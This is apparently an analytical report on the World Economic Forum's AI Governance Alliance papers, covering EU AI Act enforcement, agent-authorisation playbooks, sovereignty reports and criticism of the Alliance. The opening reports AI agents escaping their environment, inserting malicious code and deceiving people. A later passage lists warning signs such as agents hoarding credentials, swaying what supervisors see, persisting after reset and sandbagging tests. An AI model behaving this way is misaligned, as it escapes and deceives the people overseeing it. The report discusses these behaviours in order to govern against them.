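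The severe risks are now harder to treat as remote. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in autumn 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, pointed to cases from that summer in which AI agents escaped their environment, inserted malicious code and deceived people.

### What governments did afterwards

Governments have since acted on three matters that the 360° report covers. Work on all three had begun before the report came out, so these actions aren't evidence that it influenced them.

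The World Economic Forum urged governments to coordinate their AI safety institutes, which test advanced models, and described a 2024 agreement on a network of these institutes as promising. The network now has ten members and has dropped the word "safety" from its name. It met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guidance on best practice in evaluation, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Kenya is the only African member and no Latin American country belongs, so the network has done better on technical cooperation than on inclusion, which the Alliance also wanted.

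More countries are building their own institutes. In June 2026, Germany decided to create one that will work with foreign partners on common standards. Wählisch (2026) notes in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that many questions about it remain unsettled.

Some governments and researchers want more than a network. Uuk reports that Finland and Norway, supported by 20 other countries and the EU, have led an initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety, but that the United States opposes international regulation. About 400 researchers went further in October 2026, calling for a body to enforce safety standards, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026).

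The 360° report advises governments to clarify whether developers may train models on copyrighted work, for instance by confirming whether an existing exemption covers such training. Supporters of licensing consider unpaid scraping to be unlawful copying, while developers argue that having to pay would constrain their models and reduce competition. The report describes both positions fairly but does not say which one governments should adopt.

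According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, the European Commission first used new powers under the AI Act in September 2026, when it asked more than 30 AI companies for information on safety, security and copyright compliance. The answers may reveal how companies handle copyrighted work, but a request for information is an enforcement step and cannot by itself provide the legal clarity that the Forum wanted.

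**Enforcing the AI Act.** The Forum warned in 2024 that the Act might strain national authorities, and the delays since then support that warning. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate one authority to police AI systems on the market and another to oversee the bodies that certify them. According to the Future of Life Institute, only nine of the 27 had clearly designated both by 17 June 2026, while twelve had made partial progress and six had designated neither. Germany's law on the Act took effect in July 2026 and gives a central role to the Federal Network Agency, which also regulates telecoms, according to Techkoll's *Tysk lag om AI-förordningen gäller från 29 juli, Bundesnetzagentur får central roll* (2026).

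Most countries with a plan have preferred existing regulators, as the Forum advised. Ireland chose 15 and planned a national AI office to coordinate their work, which is close to the compromise in the 360° report. Spain has a dedicated agency, as the Forum noted, but the agency shares supervision with sectoral authorities. Poland's bill would create a new commission.

The Forum was less accurate about which regulators would lead. It thought that countries with a data protection authority tended to rely on it for AI, and suggested that France might do so. France's bill instead gives the coordinating role to its competition and consumer authority. According to the Future of Life Institute's list, at least nine countries have chosen or proposed a communications regulator to lead or act as the main contact, while only Luxembourg's draft law makes the data protection authority the main regulator.

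Researchers at the European Parliament warned that spreading the work among regulators could lead to uneven enforcement, according to Shadow AI Watch. But central enforcement is short of staff. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Commission gained its powers over the most advanced models in August 2026.

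## Later reports, use by others and criticism

The World Economic Forum had promised a fuller list of guardrails and a checklist for the *Presidio AI Framework*, but the Alliance's timeline lists no later report on it. The framework's working group turned instead to AI agents, systems that plan and take actions, such as sending an email or changing a database, as well as producing text.

### What became of the promises

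The Alliance has partly kept its promise of a fuller list of guardrails and a checklist, but for organisations that deploy agents. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2025) comes closest to the fuller list, with a table of nine baseline safeguards. The 2026 report of the same name comes closest to the checklist, with a long table of tasks and completion criteria. A company that builds a foundation model still has only the original six guardrails. The agent papers also cover what to do when a system is retired, which the Presidio framework does not.

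The Alliance has made less progress on measuring responsibility. The 360° report did not define its "responsible AI metrics". The Forum's 2025 playbook on responsible AI advises companies to define their own metrics and to prefer tests designed for their own uses of AI over generic benchmarks. This is reasonable advice for a company, but it still leaves governments without a common measure.

### A playbook for responsible AI

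The World Economic Forum's *Advancing Responsible AI Innovation* (2025), written with Accenture, builds on the 360° report and addresses companies as well as governments. It starts from a survey by Accenture and Stanford University that sorted 1,500 companies into four stages of maturity. In 2025, 81% were in the first two stages, meaning they had at most a strategy they had barely begun to apply, and less than 1% had reached the fourth.

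The Forum points out that the share of companies in the third stage rose from 14% to 19% in a year, but the share in the lowest stage also rose, from 8% to 14%. Only 14% of North American companies were in the third stage, compared with 29% in Latin America and 28% in Africa and the Middle East. The samples from those last two regions were small, at 104 and 78 companies, but the results show no sign that rich countries' lead in AI policy carries over to company practice.

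The playbook consists of nine "plays", each with actions for companies and for governments. The most concrete advice for companies is to:

- appoint a senior leader whose main job is AI governance, and separate the teams that deliver AI systems from those that check them
- keep an inventory of every use of AI, with its purpose, data sources and owner
- decide in advance which incidents should trigger an internal review or an external report
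- include responsible AI criteria when buying tools from other companies.

Governments should standardise incident reports and give some legal protection to companies that file them. They should also test draft rules with the people affected before adopting them, and protect both whistleblowers and workers' right to organise.

The most useful part of the playbook distinguishes commitments, claims and evidence. A company's published principles are a commitment, its own report on its practices is a claim, and an outside certificate is evidence. The World Economic Forum acknowledges that little public evidence links commitments to what companies do, and concludes from the G7's voluntary code for AI developers that commitments alone are not enough. By this standard, a company that announced it was following the *Presidio AI Framework* would be making only a commitment.

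The Forum also suggests in the playbook that governments could avoid unnecessary regulation if enough companies show that they manage risks well, but its own survey gives little reason to expect enough companies to do so soon.

### Deciding how closely to supervise an agent

The November 2025 paper, written with the consulting firm Capgemini, advises organisations to describe an agent before deciding how to supervise it. The description covers the agent's function, breadth of tasks, predictability, autonomy, authority, use and environment.

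The most important distinction is between autonomy, which is how far the agent decides for itself what to do, and authority, which is what its permissions allow. In the World Economic Forum's example, a robot vacuum cleaner has medium autonomy because it finds its own way around a home, but low authority because it can only sense, move and vacuum. An organisation can therefore reduce the danger from a very autonomous agent by removing permissions, without changing the underlying model.

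The organisation then tests the agent in a sandbox, pilots it under close monitoring, and fully deploys it only once it has proved reliable. In risky or unpredictable settings, a person approves each important action. In more stable settings, the agent acts within set limits while a person watches and can step in. The nine baseline safeguards apply to every agent. They include limiting its access to what its task requires, logging all its actions, assigning it a unique identifier, and having a manual procedure ready so that critical work can continue without it.

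The Forum concedes that setting thresholds for acceptable risk "remains a central challenge", and it doesn't propose any. Two of its four examples are a vacuum cleaner and a self-driving car, which are odd choices for a paper mainly about agents built on language models.

### A written authorisation for each agent

The May 2026 playbook, also written with Capgemini, is more practical. The World Economic Forum observes that organisations can often describe what an agent is able to do but not what it is allowed to do in a particular job. It proposes that they write an Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP) for each deployment.

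Suppose the bank in the earlier example replaces its letter-writing model with an agent. The seven sections of the profile might read as follows:

- **Identity and scope:** the agent handles letters about overdue personal loans, and a named manager is accountable for it.
- **Operating context:** it works with the loan database and the letter system, in one country.
- **Authority:** it may read balances and draft letters, needs an employee's approval to send one, and may never cancel a debt.
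- **Controls:** the letter system rejects any letter without an approval, so this limit does not depend on the agent following instructions.
- **Evidence:** the agent must stay below a set error rate before release, and below a stricter one before it gains more authority.
- **Monitoring:** logs allow the bank to reconstruct how each letter came about, and staff record incidents and changes.
- **Sign-offs:** the manager and a risk officer approve the release and set a date for the next review.

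After six good months, the bank might let the agent send routine reminders by itself. The Forum calls the test for such a step a "promotion gate". If the bank then added a second agent that could change repayment dates, the first agent could not get a date changed by asking the second, because an agent cannot pass on authority it does not have.

The Forum acknowledges that human reviewers get tired, defer to the machine and may not understand its reasoning, and that an agent can act faster than anyone can check. The playbook recommends rotating reviewers, testing them on cases with known answers and saving their attention for consequential actions. Fixed rules in software can handle some of the other checks.

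It also lists warning signs that should lead to immediate containment, such as an agent accumulating data or login credentials, trying to influence what its supervisors see, persisting after a reset or deliberately underperforming in tests. This improves on the 360° report, which mentioned power-seeking but did not describe its signs. Deliberate underperformance will be hard to spot because it may look like ordinary weakness.

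The bank would still have to choose its own error rates. The Forum calls the ACAP an early contribution. It is based on working group meetings, workshops and interviews, so it is supported by practitioners' experience rather than a measured reduction in accidents. The playbook also has no general method for resolving conflicts between agents from different organisations, such as a buyer's agent and a seller's agent with incompatible limits.

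### From governance to adoption and sovereignty

The World Economic Forum's timeline lists thirteen reports or series after the 360° report. The table sorts them by main subject, based largely on their titles.

| Main subject | Number | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Agents and responsible AI | 4 | *Navigating the AI Frontier* (December 2024), *Advancing Responsible AI Innovation* (September 2025), the two *AI Agents in Action* papers (November 2025 and May 2026) |
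| Adoption and business transformation | 5 | *Industries in the Intelligent Age* series (January 2025), *Proof over Promise* (January 2026), *Organizational Transformation in the Age of AI* (March 2026), *Asia's Human-led AI Opportunity* and *The AI-First Operating System* (June 2026) |
| Competitiveness and sovereignty | 3 | *Blueprint for Intelligent Economies* (January 2025), *Rethinking AI Sovereignty* (January 2026), *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (May 2026) |
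| Energy | 1 | *From Paradox to Progress* (December 2025) |

Three of the Alliance's first four papers were about safety or regulation, compared with four of the next thirteen and one of the seven from the first half of 2026. The table probably understates the shift, because it counts the industry series once, although the series contains nine reports, according to Digitalisation World's *Advancing AI transformation*. The Alliance still publishes on governance, and its recent advice on agents is more detailed than anything it published in 2024, but it now presents governance largely as a way to adopt AI with confidence. In its 2025 playbook, the Alliance promises to turn responsible AI into "a competitive advantage".

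The sovereignty reports, both written with the consulting firm Bain & Company, are about how much control a country has over the AI it depends on. The January 2026 paper recommends that governments combine local investment with trusted foreign partners, according to Computer Weekly. It estimates that the United States and China receive about 65% of global investment in the AI value chain, so few other countries could build the whole chain themselves.

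The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) develops one form of partnership, the digital embassy, in which a country stores data or runs computing abroad but keeps them under its own law. Estonia does this in Luxembourg under a treaty. The Forum's framework for such agreements covers political commitment, legal basis, data management, technical safeguards and operating rules. Under it, the two countries should agree, for example, on who can see the data, how to settle disputes and how the country that owns the data can move it elsewhere.

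This makes the Alliance's earlier call for countries to share computing power somewhat more concrete. A country short of land or energy could get capacity quickly without paying for its own data centre up front, but it would still need a willing host. The World Economic Forum acknowledges that a power imbalance between host and guest can worsen the problems of trust, and that a host might need the capacity itself when demand surges.

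### Press coverage and signs of use

Some early coverage reproduced the Forum's own words. IT Edge News' *AI Governance Alliance Calls for Inclusive Access to Advanced AI* carried the same statement by Accenture's Paul Daugherty as the World Economic Forum's (2024) release. The website eTrade for all republished Li's article about the papers. A year later, Digitalisation World opened its report on the industry series with a sentence from the World Economic Forum's release, *Advancing AI Transformation* (2025).

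Coverage by other outlets was mostly descriptive. Digital Watch's *The AI Governance Alliance of the World Economic Forum unveiled the Presidio* summarised the framework's aims and the problems it addresses. Alleyne (2025), in *9 Guidelines on Advancing Transformative Responsible AI*, led with the finding that less than 1% of organisations had put responsible AI fully into practice. ComplexDiscovery's *Digital embassies get a global rulebook in WEF and Bain white paper* (2026) added some context, describing the white paper's framework as a formal version of earlier improvised deals between pairs of countries.

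Several companies have also written about the papers. The compliance firm Schellman published an overview, *WEF AI Governance Alliance Briefing Papers*, and Baig and Khan (2024) explained the framework in *The Presidio AI Framework*, on the website of their employer, the data security company Securiti. Such articles show that the papers reached people who advise other companies, but not that anyone has applied them.

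Publicity from contributors is even weaker evidence. *Rewriting the Playbook for Agentic AI*, by frog, promotes the November 2025 paper, which frog's parent company, Capgemini, helped write. Women in AI's *AI Agents in Action* (2025) highlights the contribution of one of the group's directors. In *Advancing Responsible AI Innovation* (2025), the law firm VdA calls its partner Magda Cocco a "guest author" of the playbook, but the Forum lists Cocco as a working group member and names three others as lead authors.

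One of the Forum's case studies describes how Workday, a business software company, mapped its existing controls to the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), then wrote a questionnaire based on it for assessing other companies' AI tools. None of the ten case studies in the 2025 playbook describes an organisation using one of the Alliance's 2024 papers in this way. This is weak evidence that the papers went unused, because the case studies were not chosen to test that.

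Governments have shown some interest in the digital embassy framework. According to Digital Watch's *Digital Embassies for Sovereign AI*, Malaysia's digital minister and a Swiss state secretary discussed it on a panel at Davos in 2026, where the aim was a kind of "Vienna Convention" for such arrangements. Their participation does not amount to adoption, which would require a treaty, law or official guideline that names the framework.

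It is unclear whether governments, standards bodies or companies have adopted any of the papers, or whether researchers have tested them. Academic citation counts would not settle either question, because a paper can cite the *Presidio AI Framework* in a list of similar documents without using it.

### Company influence and the case for broad membership

The descriptive coverage includes little about what critics think of the papers, and it does not amount to approval. Harris Gleckman, a former United Nations official, made an older criticism of the multistakeholder model in general. In work for the Transnational Institute, a research and advocacy group based in Amsterdam, Gleckman has argued that the organiser of a multistakeholder body decides who counts as a stakeholder. Gleckman also objects that the participants are not accountable to the public and that these bodies can displace cooperation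 between governments.

Gleckman made this case years before the Alliance existed, so he was not judging the Alliance's advice. The first objection clearly applies, since the Forum runs the Alliance and organises its working groups. The second is weaker, because the Alliance only gives advice, which governments can ignore.

The third criticism has some merit. The World Economic Forum's 2025 playbook suggests that governments consider joining "multilateral forums" and gives the Forum's own Alliance as an example. "Multilateral" usually describes bodies made up of states, which negotiate on behalf of their populations, and the Alliance is not such a body.

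The playbook warns governments to deter companies with ulterior motives, such as regulatory capture, from helping to test draft rules, and to prevent any one group from having too much say over what counts as harm. But one of its examples of such testing is Open Loop, a Meta-led project that tried out a framework to inform the EU's debate on regulating AI. Meta knows a great deal about how AI rules would work in practice, but it also has a lot to gain from lenient ones, a conflict the Forum doesn't discuss. Like the safeguards in the 360° report, the playbook's warnings are advice to governments rather than rules for the Alliance.

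The World Economic Forum defends the Alliance's broad membership on the grounds that it brings together different perspectives and includes people whom discussions of AI governance usually leave out. In the foreword to the 2024 series, the Forum describes the Alliance as "a forum for all".

The contributor lists partly support this. The 2025 playbook's working group included people from UNICEF, Australia's online safety regulator, the Kenyan technology non-profit Ushahidi and the Center for AI Safety, as well as from ByteDance, Microsoft and Mastercard. Contributors to the May 2026 playbook, which covers how to identify and authorise agents, include a specialist in digital identity for AI from the security company Keyfactor. Some of the advice, such as protecting workers' right to organise and making some reporting compulsory, is also not what companies would obviously ask for.

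The lists are less convincing as evidence of balance. At least three of the six company case studies in the 2025 playbook feature a firm that helped write or review the playbook: Accenture, Infosys and the telecoms group e&. The Forum could answer much of the criticism by publishing the comments it receives on its drafts, as many regulators do after a public consultation.
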